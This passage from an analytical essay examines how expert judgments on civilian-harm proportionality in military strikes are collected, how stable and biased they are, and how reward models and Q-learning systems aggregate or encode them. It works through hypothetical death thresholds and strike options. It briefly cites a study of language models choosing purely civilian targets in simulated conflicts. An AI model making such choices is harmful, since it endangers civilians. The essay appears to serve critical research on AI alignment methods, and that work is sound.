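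Stability here is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that matched that person's more frequent choice, so it ranges from 50 to 100 percent. On three easy pairs, over 99 percent of all answers favored the same patient, and average stability was also at least 99 percent. On three controversial pairs, the majority choice received 53, 63 and 72 percent of answers, and average stability was between 86 and 88 percent, with individual participants ranging from 50 to 100 percent. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

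On the pair that split 53 to 47, two people would disagree about half the time. The mean and spread of the stability scores imply that one person's answers on two occasions differed about one time in five. That rate would be zero in the invented population A and one in two in the invented population B. Most of the division over this pair was therefore stable disagreement, but a substantial part came from people wavering.

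Accidental choices explain little of the inconsistency. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in less than 2 percent of trials. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, because on the controversial pairs people took longer when they departed from their usual answer than when they gave it. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for unusual answers and 9.1 seconds for usual ones.

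The better explanation is that these were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices, which gave each feature a weight and each patient a score. On the controversial pairs, participants' answers were more stable when the two patients' scores from their own model were further apart (correlation 0.43). Similarly, we would expect an officer with a threshold of about 50 deaths to waver at 45 but not at 5. Anyone collecting judgments who repeats only easy cases will find almost perfect stability and won't learn how stable answers are on hard cases.

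The participants were not doctors, and no patient depended on their answers. Those who kept going for 300 answers may have been more conscientious than those who dropped out. Training might make officers' answers more stable than these participants' answers, but a rater has to weigh more facts in a proportionality vignette than in a list of five features.

### Strictness, particular reactions and changes of mind

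For harm thresholds, an analyst can measure how much each kind of variation contributes. On the logarithmic scale, a rater's answer to a case on one occasion is

log₁₀ T = m + r + s + e,

where m is the middle of the panel's answers to the case, r is the rater's overall strictness, s is the rater's particular reaction to this case, and e is the change between occasions. An officer who has lost soldiers to rocket fire might be unusually permissive about the workshop and ordinary about everything else. That difference belongs in s.

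Suppose the variances of r, s and e are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Their sum is 0.50, so the standard deviation is about 0.71. Since 10 to the power of 0.71 is about 5, a typical rater's answer is five times higher or lower than the middle. If 20 raters each answer once, the variance of their average is 0.50/20 = 0.025, which corresponds to a factor of only 1.4. With a middle of 50 deaths, the uncertainty in the average runs from about 35 to 72, while individual answers commonly range from 10 to 250. Averaging does not reduce the disagreement between raters, so a collector who publishes only the narrower range makes it look as if the experts nearly agree.

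More questions would not reduce the uncertainty about the panel's overall strictness, because the same lenient and strict people answer every question. Even with thousands of cases, the average strictness of 20 raters would still have a variance of 0.25/20, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.3.

Repeated answers let the analyst estimate all three variances. When a rater judges the same case twice, the two answers differ only by the changes between occasions. The variance of that difference is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, so the analyst halves it to get 0.10. One rater's answers to different cases share only the rater's overall strictness, so their covariance (how much they rise and fall together from rater to rater) is 0.25. Answers to the same case on two occasions also share the rater's particular reaction to that case. Their covariance is 0.40, so the variance of that reaction is 0.40 − 0.25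 = 0.15. If everyone had answered each case only once, the analyst could still find the 0.25 for strictness but could not separate the other 0.25 into stable reactions and noise.

In this example, 80 percent of the variance is stable. Even if the collector could remove every change between occasions, a typical rater would still differ from the middle by a factor of 4.3. Repeating cases also makes the average less certain for the same number of answers. If ten raters each judge a case twice, the average is uncertain by a factor of 1.6, compared with 1.4 if twenty raters each judge it once. It therefore makes sense to repeat only some cases, including close ones.

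A rater's strictness can also shift for a whole session. A tired rater may be stricter about every case that afternoon, so repeating a case an hour later would not reveal the change. The collector needs to repeat some cases on different days.

### What agreement coefficients add and miss

Collectors often summarise a panel with an agreement coefficient. The simplest measure, the percentage of times two raters agree, can mislead when one answer is common. Two people who label 90 percent of attacks "not excessive" at random will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff developed, corrects for this:

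α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

Here Dₒ is the disagreement between raters who judged the same case, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the answers were shuffled among the cases. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. It works with any number of raters, with missing answers, and with labels, graded scales or numbers.

Alpha depends heavily on which cases the collector includes. Suppose a panel judges ten attacks. Everyone accepts four, everyone rejects another four, and the panel splits evenly on the last two. Two raters disagree half the time on a split case, so the observed disagreement (Dₒ) across all ten cases is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Half of all the answers are "excessive", so the disagreement expected by chance (Dₑ) is 0.5 and alpha is 0.8, which many researchers accept as reliable. On the two split cases alone, alpha is about 0. A collector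 can turn a failing score into a good one by adding easy cases, so an auditor should ask for a separate alpha for the close ones.

Alpha also doesn't distinguish noise from stable disagreement. For thresholds on the logarithmic scale, with a large panel, it is approximately V/(V + 0.50), where V is the variance between cases and 0.50 is the combined variance from noise and stable disagreement in the example above. In that example, 0.40 is stable disagreement and 0.10 is noise, but alpha would be the same if those amounts were swapped. On the question about 45 deaths, alpha is about 0 for both population A and population B.

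An analyst learns more by also calculating the coefficient within raters, treating each person's first and second answers as if they came from two people. Population A then scores 1 and population B scores 0. For the kidney pair that split 53 to 47, people disagreed with their own first answer one time in five, and two different people disagreed one time in two. The coefficient is therefore about 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6 within people and about 0 between them.

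### Errors that repeat themselves

Stable answers can still be wrong, because a legal adviser who mistakenly applies the criminal test of "clearly excessive" will do so every time. A whole panel can also share a mistake. The best evidence on a shared error in this field comes from Broude and Levy, who tested lay people, legal experts and people with field experience for outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the commander knew.

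*How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) describes the experiment, in which participants read about three hypothetical attacks, one based on a real case from September 2009. The Taliban had stolen two fuel trucks from NATO forces, and the trucks were stuck on a river bank in northern Afghanistan, where local people had come to siphon off the fuel. An American jet bombed the trucks after a call from German forces, killing up to 142 people, most of them civilians. German prosecutors cleared the officers who had called in the strike after finding that they did not know civilians were there.

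All participants read the same facts about the decision behind each hypothetical attack, but some then learned that civilians had died and others that none had. Most participants tended to call the attack unlawful if civilians had died and lawful if none had, and every group showed some of this bias. Furze lists four groups: Israeli students with field combat experience, Israeli students without field experience, Australian officers, and students in Melbourne. The Israeli students with field combat experience were the least affected, and the Australian officers also did relatively well. Broude and Levy conclude that people with operational experience may be less prone to the bias than legal experts.

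The researchers could randomly assign outcomes but not combat experience, so something else about the experienced students may explain their result. Levy also warns against simply handing investigations to experienced officers, since overconfidence can be as strong a bias.

Asking raters about the same item twice would not reveal outcome bias. Suppose that 40 percent of a panel would call an attack unlawful without knowing how it ended, and 70 percent would do so after reading that many civilians died. If the raters saw the same file again, they might all repeat their answers. Two randomly chosen raters would also agree more often when they knew the outcome, 58 percent of the time instead of 52. To detect the bias, a data collector has to give different raters different outcomes for the same attack, or none, and compare the groups.

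Kremnitzer suggests asking how many deaths among our own civilians we would consider justified if the enemy gained a similar advantage. This question could expose another stable error. A rater who accepts 50 deaths on the other side and 5 at home may give the same two numbers each time, but if the cases are otherwise alike, the rater is not applying the same tradeoff between civilian harm and military advantage to both.

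The same problem affects attempts to learn only from cases where experts are consistent. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) used records from a child maltreatment hotline, where a single call worker decided each case. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions, then estimated how much each worker's past decisions influenced each prediction. If a prediction had high confidence and depended on many workers' decisions, they inferred that the workers would agree. Strike records also usually have one commander per decision, so an analyst could look for consistency in the same way.

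De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts can be consistent because they share a false belief or a bias, and that the data alone cannot rule this out. Where experts are not consistent, their method instead uses a recorded outcome, such as whether a child later went into foster care, but judgments of excessive harm have no such outcome.

### Preferences made on the spot

The analysis so far has assumed that a rater has a threshold, even if it moves. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research to question this assumption for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems against a reward model. Some survey respondents have no opinion but answer anyway to be cooperative, and psychologists call these answers non-attitudes. Others form a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. People may choose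 option A over option B but rate B higher, or choose differently when they read "10% mortality" instead of "90% survival".

The researchers looked for such answers in two datasets in which ordinary people scored AI responses or the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. In one, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, the researchers found three pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording, and a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points 17 percent of the time. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

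Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement faults, and genuine preferences. They recommend treating each differently. Of 44 cases where a rater scored identical content inconsistently, they classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions apply only to inconsistent answers. The classification also depends on their view of whether the content gave a person anything to have a preference about.

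Unlike these raters, experts in the proportionality rule have studied the question and have plenty to weigh in a case about civilian deaths. Their answers also show patterns that random answers would not produce. Non-attitudes typically have no connection to a person's related attitudes, but political views strongly predicted the answers of the 331 Israeli lawyers described earlier. Those lawyers also responded sensibly to several of the relevant facts, and the officers and scholars questioned by Statman and colleagues responded sensibly to the value of the target.

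Officers have no exchange rate to apply when they choose an exact number, so one who writes "50" may be considering a figure for the first time. The officer may sincerely believe that a headquarters justifies more deaths than an air base and still make up both numbers on the spot. Expertise does not guarantee stable answers, since De-Arteaga and colleagues note that studies of experts generally find low overall consistency. The argument about constructed preferences therefore seems weak for comparisons between targets and much stronger for numerical thresholds.

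A collector could check whether an officer's answers are stable by varying the case. An officer who would accept up to 50 civilian deaths should accept 30 and reject 80 in later versions. The answer should also be the same whether the vignette says that 8 of the 40 people in a building will die or that 32 will survive. If an officer accepts an attack in three out of four equivalent versions, the collector can reasonably record a weak preference for it, unless the answer depends on the wording. A model trained on answers like that would learn to score the wording of a case instead of the attack it describes.

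Ghafouri and colleagues found that discarding inconsistent raters altogether reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Inconsistent raters also tended to give lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65. Part of that link might come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Proportionality panels have a similar problem because raters who never weigh anything are the most consistent. Suppose that 6 of 20 raters reject every attack that would kill a civilian. The other 14 weigh each case, and 12 of them accept the attack in question, so the panel accepts it 12 to 8. The collector then removes 7 of those 14 because they changed their answers on other close cases. If 6 of the 7 had accepted this attack, the panel now rejects it 7 to 6. Raters who would permit any number of deaths would also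 pass the filter and could shift a panel toward acceptance. The collector should keep the wavering answers and record how often each rater wavers.

### What written reasons and discussion can repair

Consistency tests also miss raters who understand the question differently but stick to their own reading. Written reasons can reveal these differences. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge AI responses and briefly justify each judgment. Three people judged each prompt, marking each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 79 percent of the prompts, two or more people approved each of at least two responses. The researchers see this as hidden consensus on several answers at once.

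The percentage alone is weak evidence for that, because participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would produce a figure of about 80 percent. The written reasons are more informative because they can show that two acceptable answers depend on different readings. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's year of independence, which is 1957 if the reader has the Federation of Malaya in mind and 1963 if the reader means the formation of Malaysia.

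In the workshop case, a sentence from each rater explaining their answer would have exposed the misread number and the assumption about the rockets, and the collector could have corrected both and asked again. But people can invent reasons after they have decided. A collector can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If a rater objects that the group will replace its rockets within a week, a version in which replacement takes six months should make that rater more willing to accept the attack.

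Discussion can make the same corrections faster and also give raters a common reading of the rule. Kremnitzer proposes bringing together experienced commanders, prosecutors, public defenders and judges for what he calls guided trials on different situations, to make up for the missing case law. If such a group agrees to count the safety of the attacking soldiers as part of the military advantage, its members' later answers will be closer together because they have adopted a convention, and a different group could have adopted the opposite one. The collector should store the convention with the data.

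Agreement reflects conformity rather than persuasion when raters change their answers because of who spoke or how many people disagreed with them. Suppose a lieutenant changes an answer from 20 deaths to 100 after hearing a colonel say 100, and can name no new fact or argument. The new answer adds no information about the case. The collector can ask the lieutenant again privately a few weeks later, preferably about a new case that raises the same issue. If the lieutenant goes back to a low number, the colonel's influence did not last. A lasting change is better evidence of persuasion, though deference can last too.

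A collector can also compare groups that discuss the question separately. Suppose the collector divides 20 raters at random into four groups of five. With the variances from the earlier example, a group's average before discussion typically differs from the middle by a factor of about 2, since the square root of 0.50/5 is 0.32. Each group then talks until all five members give the same number. If the four numbers still differ from the middle by a factor of about 2, each group has probably just settled near its own average. If all four are close together, shared facts or arguments are a more likely explanation, unless every group deferred to a senior officer and those officers had the same training. Alpha would be misleading here because answers within each group are no longer independent.

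## What a single reward model does with divided judgments

An organiser can learn which disagreements in a panel are stable by repeating cases and asking for reasons. The usual next step is to fit a reward model, which gives each option a single score even when the panel is divided. The resulting ranking then depends partly on the raters' views and partly on how the developer prepared their answers and which options they saw, neither of which they control.

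### One score for every rater

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score r. The probability that a rater prefers option a to option b is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))),

where exp(x) means e to the power x. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean that each option wins half the time, a gap of 0.41 means that the higher option wins 60 percent of the time, and a gap of 2.2 means 90 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. In the workshop case, six of ten raters preferred the large bomb to the small one, so the fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

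The formula has no term for who the rater is. It uses one set of scores for everybody and treats differences in their choices as chance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that applies voting theory to AI training, points out that this makes raters interchangeable and treats their conflicts as noisy observations of a shared truth. That would suit a panel whose members all waver around the same threshold, but not one split into two fixed camps.

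An auditor can check the assumption because the formula implies that odds multiply. If raters prefer a to b by two to one, and b to c by two to one, they must prefer a to c by four to one. A panel with two camps can easily break this rule.

### The average share of contests won

Suppose a panel of raters ranks three responses to a target: strike now, wait, or abort. Of the raters, 55 percent rank strike first, then wait, then abort. The other 45 percent rank wait first, then abort, then strike. Strike therefore beats each alternative by 55 to 45, and everyone prefers waiting to aborting.

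No set of scores can reproduce these answers. The unanimous preference for waiting over aborting requires a very large gap between the scores of those two options. Striking narrowly beats waiting, so it should also beat aborting almost unanimously, but 45 percent of the panel would rather abort than strike.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved how training resolves such conflicts. When hidden context affects the answers, as the rater's identity does here, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. This is a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of its comparisons that it wins. For the three options, the shares are:

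- wait: (0.45 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.725
- strike: (0.55 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.55
- abort: (0.45 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.225

Fitting the formula to these answers gives scores of about 0.53 for "wait", 0 for "strike" and −0.99 for "abort". The model therefore ranks "wait" first, although a majority of the panel prefers to strike. The table compares the panel's choices with the ones these scores predict.

| Comparison | Panel | Fitted model |
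|---|---|---|
| Strike preferred to wait | 55% | 37% |
| Strike preferred to abort | 55% | 73% |
| Wait preferred to abort | 100% | 82% |

Every individual prediction is wrong by 18 percentage points, but the averages are right. The model predicts that Wait wins 63 percent of the time in one contest and 82 percent in the other, which averages to 72.5 percent, the same as in the panel. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the averages always match. At the best fit, no slight change to any one score improves the fit, which is true only when each option's predicted average equals its observed average. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must follow the order of the observed averages. The survey traces the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

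Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result under three conditions: unlimited data, a collector who picks pairs of options uniformly at random, and training that can give any option any score. Real projects meet none of them exactly. Halpern and colleagues show that when some options come up more often than others, the average gives more weight to comparisons with those options. In the example, wait leads if abort makes up more than a tenth of the options the collector draws, and strike leads if abort makes up less.

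The third condition matters because a neural network cannot set each score separately. It uses the same parameters for every case, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose scores are weighted sums of features can rank option A above option B even when every rater prefers B. This cannot happen when scores are unrestricted. Training finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons together, and the resulting ranking can contradict a unanimous preference if that preference depends on features that matter little in other comparisons.

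### Whether the compromise is a good one

Putting wait first has some merit, since every rater ranks it first or second, while 45 percent rank strike last. The Borda count rewards broad acceptability and penalizes options that divide people. A committee that had to settle on one answer might reasonably choose wait too.

But the developer may not know that the training method builds in this choice, and waiting has its own consequences if the rockets will move tomorrow. The comparisons also don't record how strongly the raters feel. The data would be the same whether the 45 percent thought striking was slightly worse than aborting or thought it was a war crime. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average strength of raters' preferences from comparisons alone when hidden context affects those preferences.

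"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The model learns to leave the grant out, although mentioning it is a minor nuisance to the majority and very valuable to the minority. A targeting panel might similarly contain two raters who know what the loss of a district's only clinic would do to its residents. Their comparisons would get no more weight than those of colleagues who barely considered the clinic.

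The reward model's ranking matches the average strength of preference if raters' valuations vary independently and in the same way for every option, with no unusual pattern in the variation. Slips and wavering might come close to meeting these conditions. A dispute over soldiers' safety probably wouldn't, because raters' valuations would vary much more for a ground raid than for waiting.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the model, which can reverse the ranking. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scores then follow a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each option wins. Strike wins two, wait wins one and abort wins none, so the model now recommends the attack, although the raters and their opinions are the same. The majority vote also makes every contest in the file look unanimous, so training pushes the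 scores as far apart as its settings allow.

Some divided panels have no majority favourite. Suppose a third of the raters rank strike, wait, abort; a third rank wait, abort, strike; and a third rank abort, strike, wait. Strike then beats wait, wait beats abort, and abort beats strike, each by two to one. Each option wins half its contests on average, so the model gives all three the same score, as it would if every rater had been indifferent.

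### How the menu decides the result

If the collector drops abort from the options in the original example, the model's recommendation changes from waiting to striking, even though nobody ranks abort first. Only the comparison between strike and wait remains, and strike wins it by 55 to 45.

Adding an option can reverse the result again. Suppose the collector keeps the abort option and adds a second strike option, in which the aircraft approaches from the south instead of the north. Every rater thinks the southern approach is slightly worse, and their rankings otherwise stay the same.

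| Options that raters compare | Average share of contests won | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Strike, wait | strike 0.55, wait 0.45 | strike |
| Strike, wait, abort | wait 0.725, strike 0.55, abort 0.225 | wait |
| Strike (north), strike (south), wait, abort | north 0.70, wait 0.63, south 0.37, abort 0.30 | strike (north) |

The northern strike gains because it easily beats a nearly identical option. Voting theorists call such options clones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates the general problem with a group choosing a restaurant, in which 52 percent prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Indian one. If the ballot lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins a vote that counts only first choices. According to the paper, the Borda count also handles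 clones badly, though there they can help an option as well as hurt it.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) extends the idea from winners to scores, requiring that adding a near-duplicate option leave all the scores almost unchanged. Halpern and colleagues report that standard Bradley–Terry training does not meet this requirement. They think the problem arises especially naturally with language models, which tend to generate many paraphrases of the same answer. Planning software could similarly propose a dozen combinations of aircraft, weapon and approach for an attack, but only one way of waiting, because there is less to vary. An organiser who lets software write the options should therefore check how many are versions of the same decision.

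### Raters who answer for effect

Siththaranjan and colleagues also infer from voting theory that raters who care about what the model will recommend have a reason to misstate their preferences. Under the Borda count, doing so can sometimes get them a result they like better.

In the example, the raters who want to strike can win by claiming to prefer aborting to waiting. If all of them do so, wait falls from 0.725 to 0.45, abort rises to 0.50, and strike, still at 0.55, comes first. Strike also wins if only 36 percent of the panel, about two thirds of the raters who favor striking, misreport.

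The other camp could anticipate this. Its members already rank strike last and would accept aborting to avoid it, so they could claim to prefer aborting to waiting. Abort would then win with 0.725, and the model would recommend the only option that nobody honestly ranks first.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters can also manipulate methods designed for raters with different preferences. For one method, they show that a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The rater does this by claiming a strong preference about a feature that matters to no rater, including the dishonest one, which gives that rater's answers great influence over the outcome.

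Entirely removing the incentive to misreport can also make the system much worse at satisfying raters. With k raters, any method that always makes honesty the best policy can, in the worst case, deliver as little as 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best system would achieve. The proof relies on a theorem about elections, which shows that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can ignore what most people want. Kleine Buening and colleagues do better only by making further assumptions and accepting a small remaining incentive to misreport.

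These results concern incentives, and neither group of researchers reports observing raters misreport. Someone paid to compare chatbot answers has little reason to do so, but an officer who expects the model to restrict future operations has more. The main obstacle to misreporting is that one rater among many rarely changes the result. An armed force that wants freedom of action could overcome this by coordinating its raters, as could an organisation that wants tighter limits.

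Repeating the questions would not expose coached raters, since they can give the same false answer every time. But an auditor might notice that their answers to different questions conflict. These raters want the strike, and waiting keeps it possible, so it is odd for them to prefer aborting to waiting, and the auditor can ask why. It may also help to compare their rankings with the harm thresholds they gave earlier, which is possible only if the file still shows which answers came from the same person.

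The institution can also get the result it wants without asking anyone to lie, because whoever writes the list of options can remove "abort" or add a second strike option. The people who write the options should therefore not report to anyone who wants a particular result, and they should finalize the options before anyone sees the answers.

### Decisive scores on divisive questions

The mathematics describes ideal training, whereas *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested what real reward models did with divided answers. It used two sets of human judgments on pairs of chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with four raters who chose the better response or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five raters who scored both responses from 1 to 5. After setting aside pairs where raters expressed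 only ties or slight preferences, the researchers found that raters disagreed about which response was better on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes into four classes: unclear requests, response style, refusals to answer, and errors in a response. More than one cause could apply to a pair. Differences over length alone played a part in 38 percent of the divided pairs they examined in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, while errors played a part in 14 and 24 percent, respectively. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes by raters. They read the pairs themselves and didn't ask the raters again, so this is weaker evidence of stable disagreement than repeating the question would provide. The percentages don't carry over to targeting because a preference for short answers has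 no obvious counterpart there, though an unclear request resembles a vignette with missing facts.

The researchers then trained Bradley–Terry models on each collection and tested them on 500 new pairs. They measured a model's decisiveness by the probability it gave to the response it preferred, which is never below 50 percent. A model trained on MultiPref's majority labels averaged 79 percent on pairs where the raters had agreed on a winner, and still averaged 66 percent on pairs that most of them had called a tie. The models separated the two responses about as strongly on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs where they agreed, even when training had included every individual answer.

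The researchers also tested whether a small gap between scores could warn of disagreement. If it could, a pair that strongly divided the raters would usually have a smaller gap than a pair that did not. Guessing would get this right half the time. The researchers' Bradley–Terry models were right 44 to 49 percent of the time, and two larger published reward models were right 40 and 49 percent of the time. A commander who took a wide gap from any of these models as a sign that experts agreed would have been misled.

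This is compatible with the formula, even though the formula implies that a model trained on every answer should give a six-to-four split a smaller gap than a unanimous vote. The models had only a few answers per pair and were tested on new pairs, so to produce a small gap they had to predict from the text that people would disagree. They learned something about which response tends to win, but almost nothing about which pairs divide raters.

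Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that developers can keep information about disagreement by training on the share of raters who chose each option. But a Bradley–Terry model can express that disagreement only by narrowing the gap between the options' scores, as it would for a panel that finds the options nearly equal. In models that also predict how widely opinions vary, doubling every score and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so choices alone can't determine the scale of either.

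*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) claims that an aggregated reward model cannot tell unanimous cases from evenly split ones. This is true of a model trained on majority labels, because a six-to-four vote and a ten-to-nothing vote produce the same label. But it does not hold for every aggregated model. If a model is trained on every individual answer, and there are enough answers for the same pair, it learns a wide gap between the two responses' scores when the vote is unanimous and no gap when it is evenly split.

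Choosing one winner can also make opinion look more lopsided than it is. Among the Malaysian raters whom Chua and colleagues studied, one of the three response positions came first on 57 of 107 prompts and another on only 14. Yet most raters accepted the former on 79 prompts and the latter on 73. Chua and colleagues trained no reward model, so their figures don't show how a model trained on the winners would behave.

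Raters can also diverge because they received different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful chatbot response and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on judgments of harm scored the harmful answer higher 4 percent of the time, and the one trained only on judgments of helpfulness did so 52 percent of the time. A model trained on both, without labels to distinguish them, did so 25 percent of the time. A targeting dataset would have the same fault if it combined answers to "is this attack lawful?" with answers to "would you order it?" and didn't record which question each rater was answering.

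When a developer uses the scores to train a second system, a modest gap between two options' scores can become a near-certain choice. A setting called β controls how strongly the training favors higher scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, if training succeeds completely, the ratio between the system's chances of choosing two options is its original ratio multiplied by exp(β × gap). In the workshop case, the panel preferred the large bomb to the small one by six to four, so exp(gap) is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If β is 10 and the system initially chose each bomb equally often, it will end up choosing the large one about 58 times as often as the small one (1.5^10 ≈ 58).

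### A model of proportionality with 54 cases

Another approach leaves out the panel and rewards a model for following a rule. *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) does this with Q-learning, in which a program tries actions and keeps a table of the expected reward for each.

The program receives four facts about an attack. Civilian injuries, civilian deaths and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent, which gives 54 possible cases. For each case the program answers "proportional" or "disproportional", gaining 10 points if the answer matches an expert rule and losing 10 if it doesn't. Its table of expected rewards starts at zero. It usually picks the answer with the higher expected reward, but sometimes answers at random so that it tries both. After training, it classified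 all 54 cases correctly, 20 as disproportionate and 34 as proportionate.

The 100 percent accuracy shows that the program learned the rule. The rule gives exactly one answer to each case, the reward reveals that answer, and the test uses the same 54 cases as the training. A spreadsheet applying the rule would get the same score. If the rule had approved attacks that caused many deaths for little military advantage, the program would have learned that just as accurately.

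The table does not mark which cases are difficult. Training draws each new case at random, so the program's answer does not affect future rewards. The expected reward for the right answer should therefore end up 20 points above that for the wrong one in all 54 cases, whether a panel of officers would be divided or unanimous.

Disagreement between experts could enter only before training, when someone writes the rule and decides what counts as low, medium or high. The officers' thresholds in the experiment by Statman and colleagues were so far apart that one officer might call 50 deaths high and another medium. Once someone has chosen a label, the program cannot detect that the choice was open to dispute.

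In Maathuis's second experiment, the injury category also includes psychological harm, whose relevance to proportionality is disputed among lawyers. Of the 54 cases, 22 are now disproportionate instead of 20, so at least two verdicts changed, and possibly more if some changed in opposite directions. After Maathuis adjusted the training settings, the program again scored 100 percent. Because it scored perfectly under both rules, the score cannot help anyone choose between them. The net change of two cases in 54 is also a poor guide to how many real attacks would be affected, because some cases must be far more common in war than others.

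The companion paper, *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* (Maathuis, 2026), trains two other learning methods on the same 54 cases. PPO again matched the rule every time. SARSA reached only about 44 percent accuracy without psychological harm and 41 percent with it, while a program that answered "proportional" to everything would have scored 63 and 59 percent. Maathuis attributes SARSA's poor result to biased updates and too little exploration. SARSA's total reward reportedly settled at about +48 per training round in the first experiment, which is hard to reconcile with 44 percent accuracy, since a program that is wrong more often than right should lose points on average. The law and the expert rule were the same for both methods, so the difference in accuracy comes from the learning algorithms.

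Maathuis presents the work as a way to encode rules and proposes testing it next with uncertain and incomplete information. One advantage of a table of 54 cases over a neural reward model is that an auditor can read all of it. An organiser could also give the cases to a panel and mark those on which the raters divide. This would show where raters disagree but the rule gives only one answer, although the labels would still be too coarse to settle those cases.

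### No published model trained on commanders

A search of research preprints in October 2026 found no reward model trained on the preferences of commanders or military legal advisers. The search did not cover news reports or company announcements, and a classified model would not appear in those either. The predictions about such a model therefore rest on mathematics and on experience with chatbots. Officers might be easier or harder to model than the people who rate chatbot responses.

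The nearest published work studies target selection and human-AI teamwork rather than how a reward model handles divided judgments. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts how often language models in simulated conflicts choose purely civilian targets and how often they choose targets with both civilian and military uses. The first count covers apparent violations of the principle of distinction. The second covers decisions that need a careful proportionality assessment, but doesn't determine whether the expected harm would be excessive. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human operator and an AI assistant who assess proportionality together over an hour. The researchers preset the starting levels at 0.50 for the human and 0.40 for the AI, and the simulated military advantage depends partly on how much authority the team has delegated.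 The study models teamwork and uses no data on people's views of acceptable harm.

*LegalRewardBench* (2026) comes closer in method, because it trains reward models on legal questions. It prioritizes questions with authoritative reference answers, drawn from legal evaluation data and judicial examinations, and builds its preference pairs from those answers. This works where the law supplies an answer that examiners accept. A collector could build pairs this way for the case of the farmer beside the ammunition dump, but not for the case of eight deaths and a store of rockets, which has no reference answer.

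## Ways to train on divided judgments without averaging them

Developers can still train on experts' answers to a case with no reference answer, but not if they insist on one score for everyone. Suppose a collector has filled the gaps in the workshop vignette and corrected the raters' misreadings, and 12 of 20 raters still prefer the large bomb to no strike. The other 8 prefer no strike because they consider eight civilian deaths excessive. A standard reward model reduces this split to a narrow gap between two scores. Several other methods preserve more information about the disagreement.

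### A spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that standard training ranks options by their average share of contests won, proposed distributional preference learning as a step towards fixing the problem. Their model predicts a range of scores for each option, to represent how the score varies with hidden context such as the rater's identity. In one version, each option gets a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve. The probability that a rater prefers option a to option b is then

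P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training fits both the means and the spreads to the recorded choices. A second version replaces the bell curve with a list of evenly spaced scores and a probability for each, so it can also represent two separate camps.

In the workshop example, suppose that not striking has a fixed score of zero. If the large bomb's score has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula predicts that 60 percent of raters prefer it to not striking, as in the panel. A mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.1 predict the same 60 percent, but describe raters who are all nearly indifferent. Comparing the large bomb with a small bomb that every rater scores at 0.5 can distinguish the two cases, because 40 percent would still prefer the large bomb under the wide curve and almost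 nobody would under the narrow one. With enough such comparisons, the model's output for the divided vignette is a curve for the large bomb with a mean slightly above zero and 40 percent of its area below zero.

The method also gives one figure for a whole dataset:

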